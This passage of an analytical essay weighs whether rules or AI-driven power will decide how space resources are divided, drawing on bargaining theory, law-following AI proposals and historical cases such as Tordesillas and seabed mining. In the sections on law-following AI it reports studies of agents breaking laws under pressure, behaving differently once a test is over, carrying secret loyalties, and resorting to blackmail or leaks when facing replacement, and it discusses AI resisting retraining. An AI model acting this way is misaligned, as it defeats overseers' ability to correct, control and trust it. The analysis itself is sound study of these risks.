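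The amount saved depends on how much extra effort increases a player's share, which nobody knows for real galaxies. If shares were proportional to effort raised to the power r, two equal players would each use up r/4 of the contested resources. With r at 0.1, each would use up 2.5% of them, and with r at 2, each would use up half, which is its entire share. Physics gives some reason to expect a low r. Raising a probe's speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy, but the probe arrives only nine years sooner over a thousand light years. But nine years might be enough to win a star if the first to arrive can hold it, and players could also compete by sending more ships instead of faster ones.

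### Building weapons to get a better treaty

Preparing to fight can benefit even a state that expects to sign a treaty. International law makes governments liable for damage that their companies do in space, yet governments subsidise research that could help those companies disrupt rivals. In *Space Pirates, or, Subsidizing Industrial Sabotage in Outer Space*, the economists Davies, Francois and Polanco (2024) argue that a government whose companies would do well in a conflict can demand better terms in a treaty that bans the conflict.

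*The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce* (2026), a later version, sets out the full model. Two governments, each with one company, first choose how much to subsidise "gunships", which stand for any investment in taking resources from others. They then negotiate a treaty that bans gunships and divides the resources. If talks failed, the companies would build their fleets and win resources in proportion to fleet size, so each government bargains with that outcome in mind. Under the treaty, nobody builds gunships or pays subsidies.

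Suppose the cost of a fleet rises with the square of its size, and a fleet of any given size costs the weaker country four times as much as the stronger one. If the two countries are equally good at bargaining, each promises to pay half of its company's costs. Without a treaty, the stronger country would build a fleet twice as large and win two thirds of the resources on average, and each side would spend 22% of the resources' total value on gunships. The treaty also gives the stronger country two thirds, but without that spending.

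If only the stronger country offered a subsidy, its share under the treaty would rise to about 69%. Both countries offer one, so the subsidies cancel out in this case, but neither government can safely stop. A ban on such subsidies would mainly help a country that couldn't afford to match its rival's.

This model supports the sceptics more than the bargaining range alone does. The treaty changes how much the parties waste, but the shares closely follow the capacity for conflict. Bargaining strength also affects the shares. If the weaker country had 60% of it, the stronger country's share would fall to about 62%. Davies and colleagues treat bargaining strength as given, so their model doesn't show whether voting rules or existing treaties could affect it.

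The model also assumes that everyone obeys the treaty and that a government gets credit for gunships that nobody has built. A real rival would probably want to see some hardware first, so part of the waste would happen anyway. The legal loophole in the story is also narrower than Davies and colleagues suggest. They stress that the Outer Space Treaty doesn't explicitly forbid aggression by private companies, but its Article VI makes states responsible for what those companies do. The basic incentive doesn't depend on the loophole, because interceptors that a government built for missile defence could improve its position in talks about space resources without shooting at a rocket.

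### Promises that a leader would later break

To settle a territorial dispute peacefully, two sides need a division that both prefer to war. The economist Herschel Grossman adds a second condition, that each side's promise not to attack must be credible. Advanced AI makes this condition especially hard to meet, because one side may become far stronger after the two make their promises as equals.

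Suppose two powers are evenly matched, but one will soon gain a lead in AI that raises its chance of winning a war to 95%. Fighting would destroy 10% of the resources. If the other power fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of them. If it waits, the rising power could expect 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% from war, so it would concede at most 14.5%. The rising power could promise half, which both would prefer to war now, but once it had its lead it would do better by breaking the promise. The other power therefore attacks now.

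If fighting would destroy 40%, the declining power can expect only 30% from attacking now, and the future leader would later concede up to 43%. A rule that reliably gave the declining power between 30% and 43% would remove its reason to attack, and the leader would never gain by going to war to overturn it. The leader might still take a little more each year, so the rule would need penalties for small violations.

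More generally, Powell shows that when the parties are patient, a rise of Δ in one side's chance of winning leads to war if

Δ(1 − c) > c

This takes a rise of more than 67 percentage points when c is 0.4, but just over 11 points when c is 0.1. Even if the declining side doesn't expect an attack, it fights because, as Fearon points out, it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

If power shifts slowly, the rising side can avoid a war by handing over a large share of the resources while it is still weak. That gets harder as the shift gets faster, and it hardly helps if the parties care about billions of years, since a few good years at the start are then worth almost nothing. Fearon mentions that the rising side could also give away or limit the sources of its new strength. An AI leader could share chips or slow its own progress. This might well keep the peace, but only by changing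 who has power over AI, and the dependence thesis is about what rules can do while that power stays fixed.

A large advantage from striking first causes the same problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shootout, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because the victim won't survive to retaliate. The yearly sharing of solar collectors described above therefore works only if the weaker side could survive the first betrayal. Powell calculates that agreements between patient rivals break down when striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a side's chance of winning by more than c/(1 − c), which is again 67 or 11 percentage points in the two cases.

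Resources in space may themselves be a source of power. Fearon's (1997) *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* studied goods such as territory, where gaining some today can make a state stronger tomorrow. As Powell explains, Fearon found that the two sides avoid war if each concession changes their strength only slightly. The stronger side keeps demanding a little more, and the weaker side keeps giving way rather than fighting, even though it knows that more demands will follow.

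Solar collectors fit this description fairly well, since each one adds a little power. War would be more likely over something that suddenly changed the odds, such as the last few satellites of a fleet that could stop all launches. If Fearon's pattern holds in space, the absence of war would be poor evidence that a rule was working, because a treaty could start with equal shares and end with 90–10 without a war.

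### Whether international law adds anything

The dependence thesis resembles an old position in the study of international relations. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer argued that institutions basically reflect the distribution of power and have no independent effect on what states do. *The Limits of International Law* (2005), by law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, made a more detailed case that states follow international law when it suits their interests, given how much power each has, and that the law itself has little or no further effect.

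Goldsmith and Posner's theory leaves more room for space rules than it might seem to. They accept that treaties can help states coordinate when they want to. Choosing a point in the bargaining range is partly a coordination problem, because both sides would rather agree on some division than fight, although they disagree about which. A purely selfish state might then respect a rule because everyone expects it to, and because rejecting the rule would reopen the dispute over how to divide the resources. Sceptics can reply that the strongest state will have picked the rule. That is often true when a treaty is new, but it is less obviously true of a 1967 treaty after AI has created a new balance of power.

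Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) is more positive. It argues that institutions make agreements easier to reach, help states learn who is cheating, and give them reputations to protect, so cooperation can outlast the dominant power that set it up. Lake and Wan (2025) note that this work and the bargaining model of war both draw partly on the economist Ronald Coase, who set out conditions for efficient bargaining: liability rules, perfect information and no transaction costs. Negotiations over space will fall well short of these conditions. Institutions could bring them closer, for instance by inspecting launches, without changing anyone's AI.

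Keohane's mechanisms need time, however. A reputation for keeping promises is valuable to a state that expects to need partners later. If AI gives one state a permanent lead within a few years, that state may never need a partner again.

John Ikenberry explained in *After Victory* (2001) why the winner of a major war might accept limits on its power. Doing so can get other states to cooperate willingly, which takes less effort than coercing them, and can preserve some of the winner's advantages for when it is weaker. A leader in space might face a similar choice. In the earlier growth example, the leading economy's share peaks at 91% and then falls to 50% as its rival catches up. At the peak, the leader might accept a permanent 70% of the solar system. But it would have no reason to settle for 70% if it could seize 91% immediately and keep it, as Davidson fears. Ikenberry's argument therefore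 applies to leaders who expect to decline and can't prevent it.

States' record of obeying treaties can't settle this dispute by itself, because states often sign treaties that require only what they would have done anyway. Some states may also obey a rule because they consider it legitimate, a motive that a model of pure self-interest leaves out.

### Secrets, indivisible prizes and third parties

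The simple range assumes both sides know the odds. In Fearon's $100 example, if each player felt certain of winning, each would value fighting at $80, and no split could satisfy both. In the version with destruction, no deal is possible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning sum to more than 1/(1 − c). If c is 0.4, the sum must exceed 1.67, which takes extreme overconfidence. If c is 0.1, it only has to exceed 1.11, as it would if one side gave itself a 70% chance and the other gave itself 45%.

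States can't always fix this by talking. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, according to Fearon, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about how good its forces were, and revealing Japan's plans would have made them less likely to work. AI seems likely to make this problem worse. A country can count its rival's rockets, but it can't easily see what the rival's unreleased model can do, and the rival might reveal how to defend against the model by proving what it can do. Inspections could help countries verify each other's rockets and perhaps their AI chips.

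Better information wouldn't remove all risk of war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. If so, the model can be used to identify when rules have room to work, but not to predict whether a given crisis will end in a deal.

Some prizes, such as control of a world government, are hard to split. Powell shows that agreement is still possible in these cases. If one side would have a 70% chance of winning the prize in a war, the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the destruction. Fearon mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But the loser may not accept the result, so indivisibility is another commitment problem. Indivisibility should matter less for cosmic resources than for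 most things, since people can divide energy into shares of any size.

Keeping the peace also uses up resources if both sides have to stay armed forever, which reduces what they save by not fighting. With c at 0.1, the bargaining range disappears if the two together spend more than 10% of the resources on deterrence that the winner of a war would no longer need. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war. A treaty limiting weapons could therefore protect a division of resources even if it never mentioned resources.

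Most of these models also treat each side as a single decision-maker. Powell considers a government that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins. Such a government may choose war even when peace would be better for the country, because it cares about its own share of the gains. A company or faction that controlled a country's AI could have the same incentive, and a rule that suited the country as a whole wouldn't necessarily stop it.

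Finally, the basic model has only two parties. With three equal powers, any two of which could defeat the third, no division is safe. If A and B agree to take half each, C can offer B 60% to switch sides, and A can then make C a better offer. Power alone doesn't determine the result, so a rule that everyone knows could influence who teams up with whom. A rule could also give rivals a reason to unite against a single leader. Suppose the leader has a 95% chance of beating its rivals one at a time but only a 70% chance of beating them together, and that fighting would destroy 10% of the resources. If breaking a rule would unite the rivals, the most the leader would concede rises from 14.5% to 37%, even though no one's AI has changed. The leader's obvious response is to buy off one rival before breaking the rule.

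## Whether rules keep their force when AI carries out orders

A president can't break a space rule alone, although most bargaining models treat each side as a single decision-maker. Other people have to plan the missions, operate the spacecraft and, if a rival objects, fire the interceptors. Any of them can refuse, for instance because the order looks illegal. Space rules might therefore restrain even a leader who has nothing to fear from other states.

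### Why rulers need willing people

In the United States, soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, explains that civil servants also have a right to refuse unlawful orders, though the extent of that right is unclear. Officials who go along with a crime may face prosecution. Companies can turn down a contract, banks can decline to lend against a mine whose ownership is disputed, and allies can close ground stations or stop supplying parts for chips.

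A well-known rule makes it easier for officers to refuse an order. An officer who refuses alone probably just loses a career, but a hundred who refuse together can stop the operation. They often can't discuss refusing openly beforehand, so it helps if they all know the same treaty and expect each other to take it seriously.

This may do little to protect space rules in particular. The duty to disobey mainly covers orders that are plainly criminal, such as shooting prisoners. Firing on a rocket with foreign astronauts aboard might qualify. Surrounding the Moon's best ice with mining robots almost certainly wouldn't, because lawyers disagree about whether that breaks the Outer Space Treaty. If an engineer resigned over it, the leader could easily replace them. Disobedience is therefore a bigger obstacle to hard lock-out than to a quiet grab.

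### Replacing the people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Small groups that wanted to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, but they will need far fewer once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials. A head of state could openly replace staff with AIs loyal to one person. Somebody could also build a secret loyalty into AI systems that the army later adopts, or a few people could get sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

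Their argument is about seizing a state, but it also applies to a leader who already holds office and wants to take space resources against the rules. AI might change less for interceptors than one would expect. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so software probably has to handle most of the interception anyway, and the people who could refuse are the few who decide what it should shoot at.

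AI could make a much bigger difference to secrecy. Stone gave a first mover only about a 20% chance of disguising a Dyson swarm as asteroid mining, mostly because telescopes might reveal it, but people might also leak the secret. Suppose each person who knows about the project has a 0.1% chance per year of telling someone. If 1,000 people know, the chance that nobody talks for four years is 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%. If AI does nearly all the work and only 20 people know, the chance is 0.999⁸⁰, or about 92%. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper on machines that obey international agreements, lists leaking among the things that loyal AI agents would do less often than people. These agents would also have less reason to fear foreign sanctions or a change of government at home.

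Companies and allies are harder to replace than staff. AI can't substitute for an ally's chip factory until the leader has built its own. An industrial explosion would eventually allow that, so the leader might need to look legitimate abroad for a few years longer than at home. If both needs disappear, the dependence thesis becomes much more plausible, because a leader could then ignore a rule without anyone's cooperation.

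### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose to address this danger by designing "law-following AI", which would refuse unlawful orders, even from its owner. They contrast it with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their owner and obey the law only when the expected disadvantages of breaking it outweigh the benefits.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of its penalties. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, by contrast, described an "internal point of view", from which people treat a rule as a reason to act even if nobody would punish them for breaking it. For rules to keep their force, an AI would only need to behave as if it had this point of view, whether or not it had one in any deep sense.

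This difference matters a great deal for space law because the Outer Space Treaty has no court and no penalties. A henchman deciding whether to break the treaty would weigh only the retaliation it could face from rivals, which depends on their power. A law-following AI would obey the treaty even if no rival could retaliate. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) makes the same point about law in general, arguing that punishments for machines, such as disabling them or confiscating their assets, are hard to design, while agents that accept the law would comply without them.

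If AIs follow the law, the wording of space law could change who gets which resources. UN negotiators have argued over a sentence stating that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation. Law-following AIs running a lunar mine might dig only if that sentence were adopted. The principles that might contain it won't be binding, but they could still affect how AIs interpret existing treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the usual rules for reading treaties, an interpreter must consider what the parties have later agreed or done about a treaty's meaning. An AI that applied these rules carefully might give the sentence more weight than a busy minister would.

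Law-following AI could also make promises more credible. In *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier forum post, O'Keefe argued that lawless AI agents make it harder for countries to commit before AGI to how they will behave after it. The earlier deal to split space 80–20 between two countries racing to superintelligence had this weakness. If the winner's AI workforce would refuse to break the deal, the other country has a reason to sign. *Treaty-Following AI* makes the same argument about promises to share the benefits of AI, which weaker countries would otherwise expect the leading country to break.

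International law mostly governs what states do with machines, not how they build them. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss this in relation to the law of war, which bans a few weapons because of their design but usually regulates how weapons are used. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't require any state to build AI that obeys it, so states would have to agree separately to build such AI or do so voluntarily. A state that did so alone might lose out to a rival whose AI had no such limits.

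### Whose law counts, and who can rewrite it

An AI that follows American law could behave differently in space from one that follows the Outer Space Treaty. American law already gives companies title to what they extract. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. So Congress could authorise an exclusive claim to an asteroid, and an AI that followed only domestic law would act on it, even though the United States would be violating the treaty.

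A government could instead withdraw from the treaty, which takes one year's notice. An AI designed to follow the treaty would then no longer be bound by it, but the notice would be public. The treaty would therefore have some effect even on a leader determined to escape it, because a leader that had to announce its plans a year in advance would find it hard to get the four-year head start that gave the first mover 99% of the collectors in Stone's figures.

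Someone must also decide what the treaty means. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI could predict how a court would rule, but they warn that this works poorly for rules that seldom reach a court. Nearly all of space law falls into that category. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses treaties that set up their own arbitration body, whose rulings the AIs would consult. Countries could then have reason to contest the choice of arbitrators, since a single ruling on the word "appropriation" might decide whether a country's machines could take apart an asteroid.

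National leaders can change what the law means without changing its text. The American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law could require the government's AIs to refuse to follow them. They also worry that a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following AI at once, and suggest sending such disputes to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

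Governments might also use training data to influence how the AI interprets the law. *Treaty-Following AI* cites the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who fear that a language model's interpretation of international law may depend more on how much text supports a position than on who wrote it. A state could publish thousands of pages arguing that permanent exclusive use of a crater is not appropriation. Human lawyers would recognise this as one government's opinion, but a model might treat it as the general view.

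If the requirement to obey the treaty covers only a country's military AI, its government can give the job to another department or to a company. Companies can't sign treaties, so each state would have to impose the requirement on its own firms, for instance through launch licences.

### Who can retrain the system

None of this helps if the leader can retrain the AI. Replacing thousands of officers takes years and is hard to hide, but a leader who controls a model might be able to change its behaviour in days, with only a few people knowing. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can durably embed legal compliance in the first place. One worry in that research is that a model may behave well when it recognises a test and differently afterwards. A model with a secret loyalty would be worse still,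 because rivals would sign a treaty believing that the AI would enforce it.

Countries could publish their AIs' instructions, but rivals would still need to verify that the systems in use have those instructions and keep them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that run only AI agents certified as law-following, similar to the treaty-enforcing chips in *AI 2027*. One advantage of this approach is that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can understand a model.

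The safeguards needn't be perfect. In the 80–20 deal, the winner values keeping the agreement at 0.89 and taking everything at 1. Suppose that if its rival caught it retraining its AI, the winner would end up with only half of the resources, worth √0.5, or about 0.71. If retraining goes unnoticed with probability s, the winner gains by trying only when

s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0.71 > 0.89

which means that s must be above about 64%. Inspections that caught just over a third of attempts would be enough to keep the winner honest.

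This assumes that the rival can still punish the leader. If the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, detecting the retraining achieves nothing, because the leader can do it openly. The AI would then have to resist retraining by its own government. That might protect the treaty, but it would also preserve any mistake in the AI's design, which is why many safety researchers want powerful AI to accept correction. Without such resistance, law-following AI constrains a leader only if someone else has a say in how it is trained or can respond when the training changes.

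### How well today's agents obey the law

Current AI systems know a lot of law. According to the workshop proceedings, GPT-5 scores almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. OpenAI's models earned at most a B on law school exams in 2022 and several A+ grades in 2025. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a major international law competition. The arguments received average to superior scores, though judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation.

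*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether AI agents break European Union law while handling ordinary requests from users with no bad intent. It covers 600 categories of request across six areas of law and evaluates how the agents use software tools, not their opinions of the rules. Giving the agents the text of the relevant regulation helped but did not ensure full compliance. The test covers only single steps, so it doesn't show whether an agent would follow the law throughout a long project.

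*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested 12 models under different kinds of pressure to violate a regulation. Compliance rates differed between models by as much as 46 percentage points under identical conditions. Financial incentives, demands from managers, pressure from employees and information about how peers had fared each caused large compliance failures. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply.

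Stating a penalty sometimes reduced compliance, because the agent began to weigh the fine against the profit. The Outer Space Treaty might therefore benefit from having no penalties. But some models also complied less when the rule wasn't phrased as a command, which is a bad sign for the voluntary principles that UN negotiators are drafting. Other models treated the regulation as binding however the researchers worded it, so compliance could depend as much on which AI supplier a government uses as on how diplomats word the rules.

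Other tests suggest the same. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to put completing the task ahead of American copyright law. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a test in which other parties pressure agents to break rules in order to succeed. It checks every step because an agent can violate a rule by leaving something out, which a check of the final result would miss. In space, an AI could build a good mine without first consulting a neighbour whose work it might disrupt, even though the Outer Space Treaty requires such consultation.

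*Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines went along with requests to cheat much more often than people did. It also describes tests in which several leading AI agents resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change of goals, often despite direct orders not to.

None of these experiments involved space law, and none tested an AI whose developers had made obedience to law a central goal. They support O'Keefe and colleagues' view that AI agents won't reliably follow the law by default. Compliance varied widely between models, which suggests that design could improve it considerably, but a state relying on a treaty would need very high reliability. A leader can give the same order to many fresh copies of an AI. If each copy refuses 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 copies agrees is 1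 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. One copy is enough if the task is to launch a single self-copying factory, but not if the task requires a whole fleet.

### An enforcing AI on every probe

In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026), Delaney and Taylor take the idea of building rules into machines much further. They propose sending an AI with every interstellar probe to enforce rules. The name comes from philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and their property and does little else.

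In one of their examples of why distant punishment would fail, someone on Earth trades favours with someone in the Andromeda galaxy and learns two million years later that the other side cheated. Some offences could also be irreversible. A settlement might create suffering on an enormous scale or, if physics allows it, trigger a process that destroys everything in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Even a tiny risk per settlement adds up. With a billion settled star systems and a one-in-100-million chance of disaster in each, we should expect ten disasters, and the chance of none is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000.

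To keep control of its star system, the nightwatchman would monitor heavy industry and any new superintelligent AIs. It could also prevent settlers from seizing other people's stars or wasting resources on a race for new ones, and perhaps enforce contracts and collect taxes. In other matters, settlers could govern themselves. Legitimate authorities could send updates to its rules, for instance through a vote of everyone. Delaney and Taylor would accept a delay in launching probes so that people could first think carefully about the design.

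They acknowledge that a code that is too broad or too hard to change could permanently block moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous settlers get around it. The surveillance would be extensive, and some people would value the future less because of the lost freedom and privacy. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other, but then they would no longer prevent suffering.

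Using several designs would make it less likely that all nightwatchmen failed together, but more likely that at least one was flawed. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that it fails everywhere. With ten, failure everywhere is practically impossible, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). One lawless star system might be enough to destroy the rest. Delaney and Taylor say they would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only its narrow code.

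The nightwatchman's code would be a space rule, since it would protect property in the stars and limit how people could compete for them. It would also be part of an AI's design. Two groups with equally capable AI could write a code that gives each group half of the reachable stars or one that lets whoever arrives first keep everything, and the choice would change who gets the stars. If AI power means capability, as it does in the dependence thesis, the thesis is false in this case. A defender could reasonably reply that deciding what the most powerful AI will enforce is the clearest example of controlling it, but then controlling AI includes writing space law.

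How well the independent-lever view holds also depends on how the AI gets its rules. The law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would look up the law in force, so diplomats could change its behaviour by amending a treaty, without modifying the AI. This fits the view well. If developers instead trained a fixed code into the AI, nobody could change the rules without changing the AI. The nightwatchman combines both approaches, because its designers would write the first code but later authorities could revise it. Those revisions would travel no faster than light, so a correction sent from Earth would take about two and a half million years to reach Andromeda.

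## Historical comparisons: did power or rules divide new territory?

Countries have divided new territory many times, usually with very unequal power. Five cases resemble the dispute over space closely enough to be useful: the Treaty of Tordesillas, the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, the deep seabed, geostationary orbit, and the law on space resources so far. For each one, we can ask who had the power to take the resource, what the rule was, who got the resource, and whether the rule changed the result. The last answer is always partly a guess, because we can't observe what would have happened without the rule. The guess is better when the parties chose between that rule and a rival one.

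We can't infer from five hand-picked cases how often rules work. People remember rules that were fought over, but tend to forget rules that everyone quietly obeyed and resources that were taken before anyone had thought of a rule. Also, no party in these cases had a decisive strategic advantage over all others, so the cases are mostly evidence about multipolar outcomes, where the dependence thesis is weakest.

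### A line through the Atlantic

When Columbus returned from the Caribbean in 1493, Spain and Portugal were the leading ocean powers, and both claimed a right to what he had found. The Spanish-born Pope Alexander VI drew a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde islands and gave Spain the lands beyond it. John II of Portugal, who had enough ships to challenge Spain, rejected the line. In June 1494, at Tordesillas, the two kingdoms agreed to move it to 370 leagues west of Cape Verde.

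If a league was about 5.9 km, the pope's line ran near 31° west, some 400 km east of Brazil's easternmost point, and would have given Spain the only claim to the South American mainland. The treaty line ran near 46° west, which put the eastern bulge of the continent on Portugal's side. A Portuguese fleet landed there in 1500.

Portugal got a better line in the Treaty of Tordesillas than the pope had given it because it was strong at sea, and it might have taken Brazil under the pope's line too, so the treaty may not show that a rule changed the division. Portuguese settlers later pushed far beyond the treaty line. More than half of modern Brazil lies on what was Spain's side, and in 1750 the two countries scrapped the line and mostly accepted whatever each already held. The treaty probably had most of its effect in the first few decades, when neither side had many people on the ground and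 both wanted to avoid a war over land they had barely seen.

Both kingdoms took the treaty seriously enough that in 1529 Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to drop its claim to the Moluccas, the islands that grew cloves. The islands were already on Portugal's side of the line, but nobody could measure longitude well enough to know that. The Philippines were also on Portugal's side, but Spain colonised them from 1565.

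France, England and the Netherlands had not signed the treaty and had no reason to respect it. Francis I of France reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that left him out. England sent John Cabot across the Atlantic only three years after the treaty, the French explored Canada in the 1530s, and the Dutch began taking the spice islands from Portugal in 1605. An agreement between the two leading AI powers could likewise hold well between them but fail once a third power could reach the resource.

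The people who already lived in the Americas had no say. Spain's advantage over them, which owed a great deal to disease and local allies, was the closest to decisive in these cases, although it didn't extend to Spain's rivals in Europe. Spain did make rules to restrain its settlers. In 1542, after a long campaign by the friar Bartolomé de las Casas, Charles V banned new grants of forced Indian labour and stopped settlers from passing on the grants they held. Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who came to enforce this. By then, Charles had already withdrawn the ban on inheritance. He sincerely wanted to restrain his own side, but he depended on distant people who profited from breaking the rule.

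### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This was a monopoly on a weapon rather than on territory, but it might have allowed the United States to decide many other matters.

The proposed rule was the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. It would punish violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began, and it wanted to keep its veto. A UN commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and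 Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

Each side had asked the other to take the first risk, so no rule took effect. The Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. The same disagreement over who takes the first risk would arise if the leader in AI offered to share control of space after an inspection system was running, while its rivals wanted their share first.

The United States never used its nuclear monopoly to impose a world order. Some people wanted it to try, including the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The American government had practical reasons not to. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American voters also wanted their soldiers home. When the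 Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States flew in food and coal for almost a year and didn't try to force its way through.

The monopoly therefore fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage, and we can't infer from it whether a leader who had one would hold back. It does show that a forecast based only on capability can be badly wrong. Someone who knew in 1945 only that the United States alone had the bomb might easily have predicted an American empire. But the United States held back because of limited means, fear and domestic politics. Rules played very little part, so the case doesn't support the independent-lever view.

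The United States also overestimated its nuclear lead. American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949. A government that thinks it has plenty of time will see less need to act or bargain while it is ahead. Whoever leads in AI could easily make the same mistake.

In 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill that full nuclear cooperation would continue after the war. Hardly anyone knew about the promise, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that made such cooperation illegal. Britain couldn't punish the United States, so it built its own bomb. A secret agreement between two governments on dividing space could fail in the same way, because the legislators and officials who have to carry it out would not know they were breaking it.

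### The deep seabed

Potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover large parts of the ocean floor, most famously in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. In the 1970s only the United States and a few other industrial countries had any prospect of collecting them.

*The United States to Issue Licenses and Permits for Commercial Seabed Mining* (2025) explains that the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind" and bars any state from claiming it. Nobody may acquire rights to its minerals except through the convention's own system. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) controls the mining and must share the benefits fairly. These rules are far more demanding than those of the Outer Space Treaty.

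The United States had prepared an alternative by passing its own seabed mining law in 1980, as a stopgap until a treaty was ready. France, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Japan soon passed similar laws. *Understanding Executive Order 14285* (Derrig and Hassanali, 2025) explains that these countries recognised each other's licences, and that each law's practical value depended on the others. Together the countries had most of the technology, so hardly anyone else could challenge a miner they had licensed. The miner could probably also have sold its metal. Derrig and Hassanali conclude that the scheme was viable in practice, whatever its legal standing.

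With that alternative available, the industrial countries refused to ratify the convention until its seabed rules changed. In 1994, a new agreement dropped the requirement to transfer mining technology to poorer countries and postponed the ISA's own mining company. Most of the industrial countries then joined the convention and let their separate scheme lapse. They had used their power to rewrite the terms, but they also accepted that from then on only the ISA could license mining on the international seabed. They could have kept the licences they already had, which suggests that they saw some value in the rule.

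The United States signed the 1994 agreement but never ratified it, because some Republican senators have always opposed the convention. For about thirty years, it still acted much as if it were bound. It had issued four exploration licences in 1984, and afterwards it only renewed old ones and sent observers to the ISA. The strongest naval power was deferring to a rule it had not ratified, but it gave up very little by doing so, since metal prices were low for much of the period and nobody else was mining either.

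That changed on 24 April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had lobbied for the order, applied within days through its American subsidiary. China, the European Commission and the head of the ISA all objected. Derrig and Hassanali think the objectors have the better legal case, partly because the American law itself refers to the seabed's minerals as the common heritage of mankind. But they doubt that any court will decide the matter, since the United States does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The Outer Space Treaty also gives no court compulsory jurisdiction over disputes.

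The rush since then has consisted mostly of claims rather than mining. Mongabay reporters calculated in October 2026 that companies had applied for or received American rights to an area of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone about half as large as the total area the international community had designated for mining there. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, which carried the analysis in The Maritime Executive, reports that some of the claims overlap with ISA contracts, with areas the ISA reserves for developing countries, or with each other. American officials can settle a dispute between two American applicants, but an American applicant and an ISA contractor have no arbiter that both accept.

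The Metals Company's application was the first to pass an early stage of review. Conservation groups sued over that decision in September, complaining that officials had kept the application's supporting documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In early November the company expected a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

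In a separate American auction on 19 November, one company bid $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre, for access to 31.5 million acres of seabed off American Samoa (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). The auction doesn't test the rule, because the area lies within American jurisdiction, where the convention allows a country to mine. Seas At Risk's *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026) strongly opposes the sale but acknowledges this, and adds that the leases don't yet permit commercial mining.

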